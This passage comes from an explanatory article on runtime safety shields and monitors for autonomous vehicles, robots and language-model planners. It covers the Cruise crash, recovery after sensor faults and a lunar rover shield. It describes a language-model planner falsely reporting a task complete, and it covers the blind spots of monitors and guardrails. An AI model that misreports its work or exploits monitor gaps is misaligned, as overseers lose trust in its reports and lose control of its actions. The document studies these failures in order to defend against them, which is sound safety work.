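The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software made the car either pull over or stay put after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In its summary of Exponent's findings, Cruise states that the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because the software had classified the collision as a side impact. A mapping error contributed, since the software didn't detect that the car was already in the outermost lane.

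So the choice of fallback depended on the estimated state, which was wrong. The software last classified the pedestrian correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact. The car's body then hid much of her from its laser sensors. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software only briefly detected them and never classified or tracked them.

The dragging ended because the software detected a residual, with one wheel turning faster than the car's motion could explain. The software wrongly attributed this to a faulty wheel-speed sensor, but stopping the car was still the right response. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Even so, five seconds passed between the first wheel spin and the final stop.

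Always pulling over is therefore not a safe fallback. Cruise's software update would have kept the car stationary in this collision, but always staying put isn't safe either, for example on a railway crossing. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have preferred pulling over because its stranded cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic. He recommends that the car not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be underneath it, and that it wait briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving.

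A shield applies the same test to a planner's commands when the state is uncertain, allowing only what is safe in every state that fits the evidence. After the impact, the pedestrian could have been beside the car or under it. Staying put would not have dragged her in either case, but pulling over was acceptable only if she was neither under the car nor in its way.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such a flaw. Cruise estimated that a collision that risked serious injury could recur with this software once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Before the accident, its cars had driven just over five million miles without injuring a pedestrian.

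The investigation has limits as evidence. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors. The firm excluded vehicle safety from its scope, and the published technical analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that both parts show the company in the best possible light, but they still contain facts that count against it. For example, Cruise calls the robotaxi's impact unavoidable in its summary, but Koopman cites Exponent's finding that braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane would have prevented it.

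### Restoring a trustworthy state

When a sensor fails, a backup controller may have no reliable state to work from. In that case, the system first rebuilds the state estimate. It excludes the suspect sensor and discards its recent readings, because the fault began before the alarm. It then predicts forward from the last trusted state, using the remaining sensors and the commands the plant has executed since then.

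Suppose the car's distance sensor raises an alarm, and the software discards the last second of readings. The last trusted reading was 90 metres, accurate to within half a metre. The wheel sensors measure the speed as 20 metres per second, accurate to within half a metre per second. The car has therefore travelled between 19.5 and 20.5 metres since the last trusted reading, so the gap to a stationary obstacle is now between 69 and 71 metres.

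Next, the system calculates how long it can wait. At 20.5 metres per second, the car needs 42 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 27 metres in the worst case. If the car holds its speed, it has 1.3 seconds before it must brake fully.

Finally, the system searches for commands that bring the plant into a target set, such as standstill, without passing through an unsafe state. The car needs to brake at about 3.1 metres per second squared if it starts immediately, and at the maximum of 5 if it waits the full 1.3 seconds. A method published by Lin Zhang, Xin Chen and colleagues in 2020 finds such recovery commands by linear programming on a simplified, linear model of the plant. Its guarantee holds if the real plant differs from that model by no more than a known bound.

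Slow faults are harder to recover from. If a small bias takes a minute to detect, the last trusted reading is more than a minute old. With a speed error of half a metre per second, the predicted gap is then uncertain by more than 30 metres in either direction. Prediction also can't reveal obstacles that have appeared since that reading, so another sensor has to detect them.

Stopping is a convenient target for a car because its position then stays fixed. A drone has no equivalent, because if it loses its position signal and tries to hover, it drifts, and uncertainty about its position keeps growing until it lands or the signal returns.

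### Telling the planner what happened

The planner may be working from its old plan even when the plant is safe and the state estimate is correct. After an override, it has to replan from the estimated state, and it also needs as input the command the plant actually carried out.

The executed command matters most to planners that infer the state from their own history. *Towards Safe World Models* describes agents with a learned model that compute an internal state

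$$z_t = e_\theta(o_{\leq t},\, a_{<t})$$

from all observations $o$ so far and all earlier actions $a$. If the history contains the proposed actions instead of the executed ones, $z_t$ describes events that never took place. Later observations may correct the error, but only if they show the difference.

This problem appeared in a test of the first shields on a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may transfer data. One rule forbids starting a new transfer until the current burst of four is complete. The test arbiter had a deliberate bug that made it miscount and start the next burst too early. The shield blocked that start, but the arbiter had no record of the override. It waited for the blocked burst to finish while the shield waited for a burst to begin. Changing that one output left the two components mismatched for several steps, and normal operation resumed only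 after the time for the blocked burst had passed.

A planner can find a better alternative if it also learns why the shield blocked a command. The same group built a shield for people who direct a surveillance drone from waypoint to waypoint. One rule requires the drone to leave a restricted zone within two steps. If the drone has already spent two steps there, the shield removes the waypoints inside the zone from the operator's list. For each removed waypoint, the shield looks for the smallest set of rules that makes it unsafe and displays the reason. A software planner could use this information as a constraint on its next search.

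Rizwan's *Enhancing robot autonomy* describes a medicine-delivery robot with a fast safety monitor and a slower planner. The monitor can slow the robot, stop it or make it retrace its last steps, and it guides the planner towards a way out. In a test with four hazards, the monitor handled two alone. At another, the robot stopped and went back, and the planner found a longer route. At the remaining hazard, the planner found no alternative and the robot didn't complete its task. This single demonstration shows that the arrangement can work, but it doesn't establish how often it does.

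### When control returns to the planner

The shields for digital circuits guarantee how soon they stop interfering. *Shield Synthesis* defines a $k$-stabilising shield. From the step when the controller produces a wrong output, this shield may change the controller's outputs for at most $k$ consecutive steps, including that one.

The choice of correction affects how long the shield must keep overriding the controller. Suppose a traffic-light controller wrongly gives both roads a green light. A second rule requires both lights to be red before green passes from one road to the other. If the shield gives only the second road green and the controller next outputs green for the first, the shield has to override it a second time to turn both lights red. If the shield instead turns both lights red immediately, it can accept the controller's next output, so one override is enough.

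The shield can't determine which permitted output the controller should have produced, so it tracks every state that a correct output could have led to and rules some out as further outputs arrive. If a second violation occurs during the recovery period, the original shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes its corrections. A later version can recover from repeated violations by tracking more possibilities.

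For some rules, no finite $k$ exists because the controller's outputs could prevent recovery from ever finishing. An admissible shield is designed for these cases. When recovery can be guaranteed within a fixed number of steps, it achieves the smallest such number. Otherwise, it chooses the correction that allows the fastest recovery if the controller's later outputs are favourable. In tests with nine sets of bus-arbiter rules, six had a $k$-stabilising shield and the other three needed an admissible one.

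These guarantees are stated as counts of outputs. A traffic light can change its output in one step, but a car that has braked needs longer to regain its speed, so shields for physical plants also need a condition on the state. Returning control as soon as the planner's command passes the check can use up the last of the safety margin. Suppose the shield takes over at 20 metres per second, when the car has 1 metre more than it needs to stop. Full braking preserves that metre. Once the car has slowed to 10 metres per second, holding speed for a tenth of a second uses exactly 1 metre, so the shield allows it if the planner still commands it. The shield then has to brake fully again, and the car stops right at the obstacle.

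Designers can prevent this by making the condition for return stricter than the one for takeover. The shield might take over when there is no distance to spare but give control back only when there are 5 metres to spare. After a sensor fault, it might also require the residuals to stay small for a set time. But a condition that is too strict can keep the planner from regaining control. In the example, the car stops 1 metre from the obstacle, so the spare distance never reaches 5 metres and the planner stays blocked even if it proposes to reverse. The rule needs an exception for commands that provably increase the distance.

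### The override loop

A planner that regains control may repeat the blocked command, and the shield will block it again. Dynamic model predictive shielding avoids some of these loops by searching for a useful recovery action.

A loop can also occur when the planner's commands change. Suppose an arbiter repeatedly tries to grant two resources at once, which is forbidden. If the shield always corrects this by granting only the second resource, users of the first wait forever, even though the arbiter keeps trying to grant it. Liveness-preserving shields prevent this. If the original controller guarantees that certain events keep happening, the shielded system does too.

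In *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement*, Ferrando and Cardoso describe agents that choose from a library of plans written by a programmer. A shield checks every command while a plan runs. If a command would break a rule, the shield stops it, returns the program to the point before the plan began and tries another plan for the same goal. It records which plans it has already tried at that point so that the agent doesn't repeat them. The record includes how deeply each plan is nested inside other plans, because a plan may legitimately call itself.

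The shield can exclude plans but can't create new ones, so the agent fails if the library contains no safe alternative. Going back to an earlier point in the program doesn't undo physical actions. If a robot has already driven into a narrow corridor when the shield rejects its plan, the next plan has to start from the corridor.

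## What changes when the planner is a language model or other foundation model?

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and used for many tasks, and a language model is one that works with text. A language model that plans for a robot may write steps such as "clear the stand" and "deliver the cargo". Its planned state is then a set of statements in text or a pattern of activations inside the network, rather than coordinates that software can compare with a sensor reading. One command may also start a task that lasts minutes. A shield that checks each movement for collisions can allow every movement even if the task itself is a mistake.

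### Wrong facts instead of wrong distances

When the planner is a language model or other foundation model, a state mismatch is often a false statement about the world, such as "the door is open" or "the gripper is empty". *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) reports that some plans for a simulated kitchen robot failed at the first or second step because they left out where the robot was or whether its hand was empty. All four language models tested had the same kinds of failure.

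A fact can also become false during the task. In one test in *PLanAR* (2026), a robot arm had to put three fruits into a bowl, and a person took the second fruit out of its gripper and returned it to the table. A version that followed its plan without checks continued as if it still held the fruit. The full system checked the effects of each step, detected the failed grasp, replanned and finished the task.

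Some systems update their facts from the plan rather than from observation. The software in *EvoPlan* (2026) checks a route before the robot drives it, but afterwards it adds the effects that its model lists for the action. The system in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) instead answers questions about camera images before and after each action and uses the answers to correct its facts.

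Verifying the whole plan in advance doesn't remove the problem. *SafeInferCom* (2026) uses a formal verifier that rejects plans with impossible or forbidden steps, but the verifier doesn't cover omissions in the model or failures of perception and execution. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a planner can interpret an instruction correctly and still send the robot to the wrong place if its representation of the scene is out of date.

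### A record that only measurements can change

The shield in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* makes its most important decisions without relying on the planner's beliefs. The planner directs a rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed lunar base. The shield keeps its own record, $\kappa$, which marks each fact as true, false or unknown. At the start, $\kappa$ contains only trusted facts, such as surveyed locations. The base's inventory list may be wrong, so the shield never copies it into $\kappa$, though the planner can use it to make guesses.

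Only two kinds of event change the record. A sensing action, such as reading the label on an item, writes the measured value. After any other action, the shield examines each effect $e$ that the action was supposed to have:

$$\kappa(e) = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if measurements confirm } e \\ \text{false} & \text{if measurements refute } e \\ \text{unknown} & \text{if they are inconclusive.} \end{cases}$$

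In the third case, the shield can lose information it had before the action. If the rover tries to lift a box and the camera can't see the result, the shield can no longer determine where the box is.

The shield then applies a stricter rule to actions the rover cannot undo. Each action has preconditions, facts that must hold before it starts. The shield allows a reversible action unless the record lists one of its preconditions as false, but it allows an irreversible action only if the record lists all of its preconditions as true. The two irreversible actions are removing a module from a powered unit, which ruins the connector, and handing over cargo, which locks the item in place. Removing such a module also requires permission from Earth, which counts as another precondition.

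If the planner proposes an irreversible action while some preconditions are unknown, the shield searches for the quickest set of measurements that would determine in time whether they hold. Reading a label takes 5.7 seconds. A request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds and must start early enough for the reply to arrive before Earth sets. If no set of measurements can do this, or if the request is refused, the rover stops.

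### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem that no irreversible action ever starts with a false precondition, for any planner and any inventory list, rests on an induction. It shows that every fact the record lists as true or false really has that value whenever the shield checks an action:

1. At the start, the record contains only trusted facts, which are true by assumption.
2. A sensing action writes a true value, because the proof assumes correct sensing.
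3. After any other action, a confirmed or refuted effect gets its true value. An inconclusive one becomes unknown, which asserts nothing. Facts outside the action's list of effects haven't changed, so their entries are still right.
4. Some facts, such as whether a breaker has tripped, can change without the rover. Telemetry re-reads all of these before every check.

An irreversible action needs a "true" entry in the record for every precondition, so every precondition holds. This argument doesn't depend on the planner, because the planner can't write to the record.

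The assumption about listed effects matters as much as the one about sensing. Suppose the shield has confirmed that a stand is empty, and the rover then knocks a box onto it during another action. That action's list of effects doesn't include "stand occupied", so the record still lists the stand as empty. A person who puts a box there causes the same error. It is reasonable to assume that nobody will do this at an uncrewed base, but not in a kitchen or warehouse.

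The theorem also covers only the preconditions that engineers wrote down, and it depends on how they divided actions into reversible and irreversible. They classed picking and placing as reversible because the rover can normally put an item back. But in five of the 58 test runs with this shield, an item ended up off its support, and the rover had no skill for picking things up from the ground.

### A false completion report

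Suppose the rover has to hand over cargo at a stand, but a container is in the way. The rover has already verified the cargo's identity, so the only unmet precondition is that the stand is empty.

| Event | Planner's account of the stand | Shield's record of "stand is empty" |
|---|---|---|
| The rover reads a label on the stand and finds the container | Occupied | False |
| The rover tries to move the container, which slips from the gripper out of the camera's view | "Container moved, stand clear" | Unknown |
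| The rover picks up the cargo, and the planner proposes the handover | Clear | Unknown, so the shield withholds the handover |
| The rover puts the cargo down and reads the label again | Occupied | False |
| The rover moves the container, and the camera confirms it | Clear | True |
| The rover picks up the cargo again, and the planner proposes the handover | Clear | True, so the handover goes ahead |

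If the shield had recorded the expected effect after the first attempt, it would have allowed the handover onto the container. The same rule applies at the end of a mission, and the system reports success only when measurements confirm the goal. In one test run, the rover completed its task but couldn't obtain the evidence, so the system did not report success.

### Results and cost in time

The evaluation used 254,000 simplified random trials and 165 runs in a physics simulator, most of them with the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as planner. No physical rover was involved. The main comparison was between the lunar shield and two simpler rules, one cautious and one optimistic:

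| Rule | Reversible actions need | Irreversible actions need | Trials with a hazardous action | Median time relative to the fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar shield | No precondition known to be false | All preconditions known to be true | 0% | 1.10 |
| Cautious | All preconditions known to be true | All preconditions known to be true | 0% | 1.50 |
| Optimistic | No precondition known to be false | No precondition known to be false | 7% | 1.13 |

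The hazard figures come from 21,000 random trials per rule with perfect sensing. They include trials in which every inventory entry was false and trials in which the experimenters sabotaged every plan with an irreversible action. Even without sabotage, the optimistic rule's plans rarely included a measurement before an irreversible step, so the sabotage was not the cause of its failures.

In the physics simulator, the language model proposed an irreversible action with an unknown precondition 19 times without sabotage, and the experimenters inserted four more such proposals. The lunar shield withheld all 23. The optimistic rule allowed all 21 that arose in its runs, eight of which were hazardous. Six of these were handovers onto an occupied stand, after which the cargo fell to the ground.

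In these runs, 0.72% of sensed values were wrong. The random trials suggest that the shield can tolerate this error rate. It allowed no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. But these trials drew each error independently, and a shadow that spoils several readings in the same way could lead the shield to allow more hazardous actions.

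The times in the table exclude the language model's computation, which took a median of 744 seconds per run with the lunar shield and 681 with the optimistic rule. The measurements were quick, but preparing for them sometimes took much longer. In one delivery, the rover was already holding the cargo when it needed a 5.7-second label reading. Putting the cargo back, reading the label and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes.

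The shield doesn't make the planner more capable. The shielded language model completed 20 of 21 runs with unforeseen faults, while the original pre-written procedures completed none. After engineers revised the procedures for six of the seven fault missions, one set completed four of those six and the other completed all six. The procedures also took less than half as long as the language model on routine deliveries.

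### Learning a guardrail from text

The lunar shield needs a list of facts and actions. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a guardrail that needs neither. It is a small language model that reads the same text as the planner and learns from the outcomes of simulated runs. Let $z$ be its internal representation of the text so far, $a$ the proposed action and $\ell(s')$ the distance from failure in the next state. The guardrail learns a value

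$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big\},$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. This is a discounted version of the recursion in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, with text in place of a physical state. A negative value means that failure is on its way even with the best later actions. The guardrail then replaces the proposal with the action that has the highest value.

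One test used a shopping agent that had to get a cart under $50 before checkout and could remove only five of its seven items. An unguarded model removed items costing $68.50 and $23.95 and could still have succeeded. Removing a $14.47 item next made success impossible, because with two removals left, the cheapest pair it could keep cost $16.99 and $34.00, which is 99 cents over budget. That removal would have passed a check on its own, since it made the cart cheaper. The guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the unguarded model. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven without special training.

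In a driving simulation, the guardrail steered a car past obstacles using a text description of distances and angles. It reached the goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A version with direct access to the true state reached the goal in 85%. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, reached it in 40%. A conventional guardrail that could only refuse had the lowest failure rate when shielding other models, but only because each refusal ended the simulation, whereas a real car would keep moving.

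The learned monitor overestimates safety, recognizing only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail to keep the car safe. It also uses the same text description as the planner, so a wrong distance in that description would cause errors in both.

In a third test, the guardrail could only give advice to a simulated driver. It cut failures from 55% to 25% with an ordinary driver, and from 68% to 57% with one who listened only to urgent warnings. Pandya and colleagues gave the guardrail the correct steering action in advance, so this test measured how well its advice persuaded the driver. The method needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, and the guardrail must be retrained for each new safety rule.

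### Dangers that a collision filter misses

According to Or, who heads the company STATE16, a barrier or collision filter can't determine by itself whether the state estimate is valid, whether the action makes sense in context, whether the site's rules allow it or whether the fallback is adequate. For example, a collision filter may let a robot drive through an empty aisle that is closed to robots. The filter also expects a motor command, while a foundation model may output a plan or a piece of code. Filters that only read the instruction can miss physical hazards, because "move to the target pallet" sounds harmless even when the robot would drive too fast to stop.

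Punching a wall and punching a person can involve the same arm movement. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CSF*, filter the output of networks that turn text into motion for humanoid robots. For each rule, the network itself generates an example of the forbidden motion, $x_{\text{unsafe}}$, and a harmless alternative, $x_{\text{safe}}$. The filter scores a new motion $x$ by

$$m(x) = -\frac{\langle x - x_{\text{safe}},\ x_{\text{unsafe}} - x_{\text{safe}}\rangle}{\|x_{\text{unsafe}} - x_{\text{safe}}\|}.$$

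The score is negative if the motion differs from the safe example in the direction of the unsafe one. In its basic form, the filter makes the smallest change that brings the score up to zero. If the robot punches while walking, this can remove the punch and keep the walk. The safe example scores zero under every rule, so a solution always exists. A rule applies only if the command resembles a forbidden act or the camera detects someone the rule protects.

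Across four motion generators, the filter cut bursts of fast, extended limb movement to 10–20% of the unfiltered rate. It preserved 88–100% of harmless motions, counting those it moved closer to a safe alternative. Each filter call took about a millisecond, but creating the examples raised one generator's time for a four-second motion from 1.6 to 7.6 seconds. The rules activated in every unsafe case, although the benchmark supplied the list of people and objects instead of using a camera. On a real Unitree G1 robot, the filter redirected a strike after a person came into view. But no rule applies if the camera misses the person and the command mentions only a wall. The mathematical guarantee concerns the score and doesn't rule out contact.

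A locally safe command can also make a mission fail, for example by using too much fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a framework that simulates each command several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and finish within its fuel budget. In 108 simulated runs with faulty commands, this raised mission success from 44% to 73%. Shields that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults. A monitor that checked only the current mission state detected some but usually reacted too late, so mission success stayed at 44%.

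The main planner in these tests followed fixed rules and was not a language model. A smaller test with a learned driving policy gave a similar improvement, from 28% to 75% over 36 runs. In all the failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback had taken over but couldn't complete the mission. It slows the car and keeps it in its lane, which doesn't help when the car has to change its route. With a four-step prediction, the monitor also rejected 8% of feasible commands in runs without faults. A mission check partly sacrifices minimal interference, since it blocks commands that endanger nobody.

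### Rules that nobody can write down in full

Someone has to specify the rules that all of these shields enforce, and a planner for open-ended tasks can get into situations nobody foresaw. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) argues that instructions such as "do not escalate conflict" are hard to turn into tests a computer can run. The same reply may calm one person and upset another. The paper also describes a trade-off between guardrails that cover a wide range of behaviour weakly and those that cover a narrow range strongly.

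One reply is that a shield doesn't need the full list. The shield in *Shield Synthesis* enforces only a few critical properties and leaves the rest of the specification to the design it protects. Alshiekh and colleagues add that simple methods may be enough to enforce safety even when the learning agent is complicated. The lunar shield supports this. Its list of facts and actions stayed the same across 16 missions, even when the causes of faults were not on the list, because the planner could only combine a fixed set of skills. Engineers therefore had to consider what each skill could damage, not every task the planner might invent.

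This works best when the irreversible actions are few and easy to identify. A household robot that can pour, cut, heat and throw things away has many more such actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that a designer can drop details that don't affect safety, but the designer has to know in advance which details those are.

Language models can help write the rules. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes RoboGuard, in which a trusted language model applies general safety rules to the robot's surroundings and translates them into temporal logic. The survey reports that RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. But RoboGuard would enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. Another method in the survey reviews completed runs, adds rules against the mistakes it finds and deletes rules that trigger too often. It can add a rule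 only after the first mistake, and it may delete a rule that triggers often because the planner keeps proposing something dangerous.

Rules for single actions can also miss dangerous combinations. Putting a towel on a cold stove is harmless, and so is switching on an empty stove, but doing both can start a fire. A shield prevents this only if an engineer has made a clear stove top a precondition for switching on the stove.
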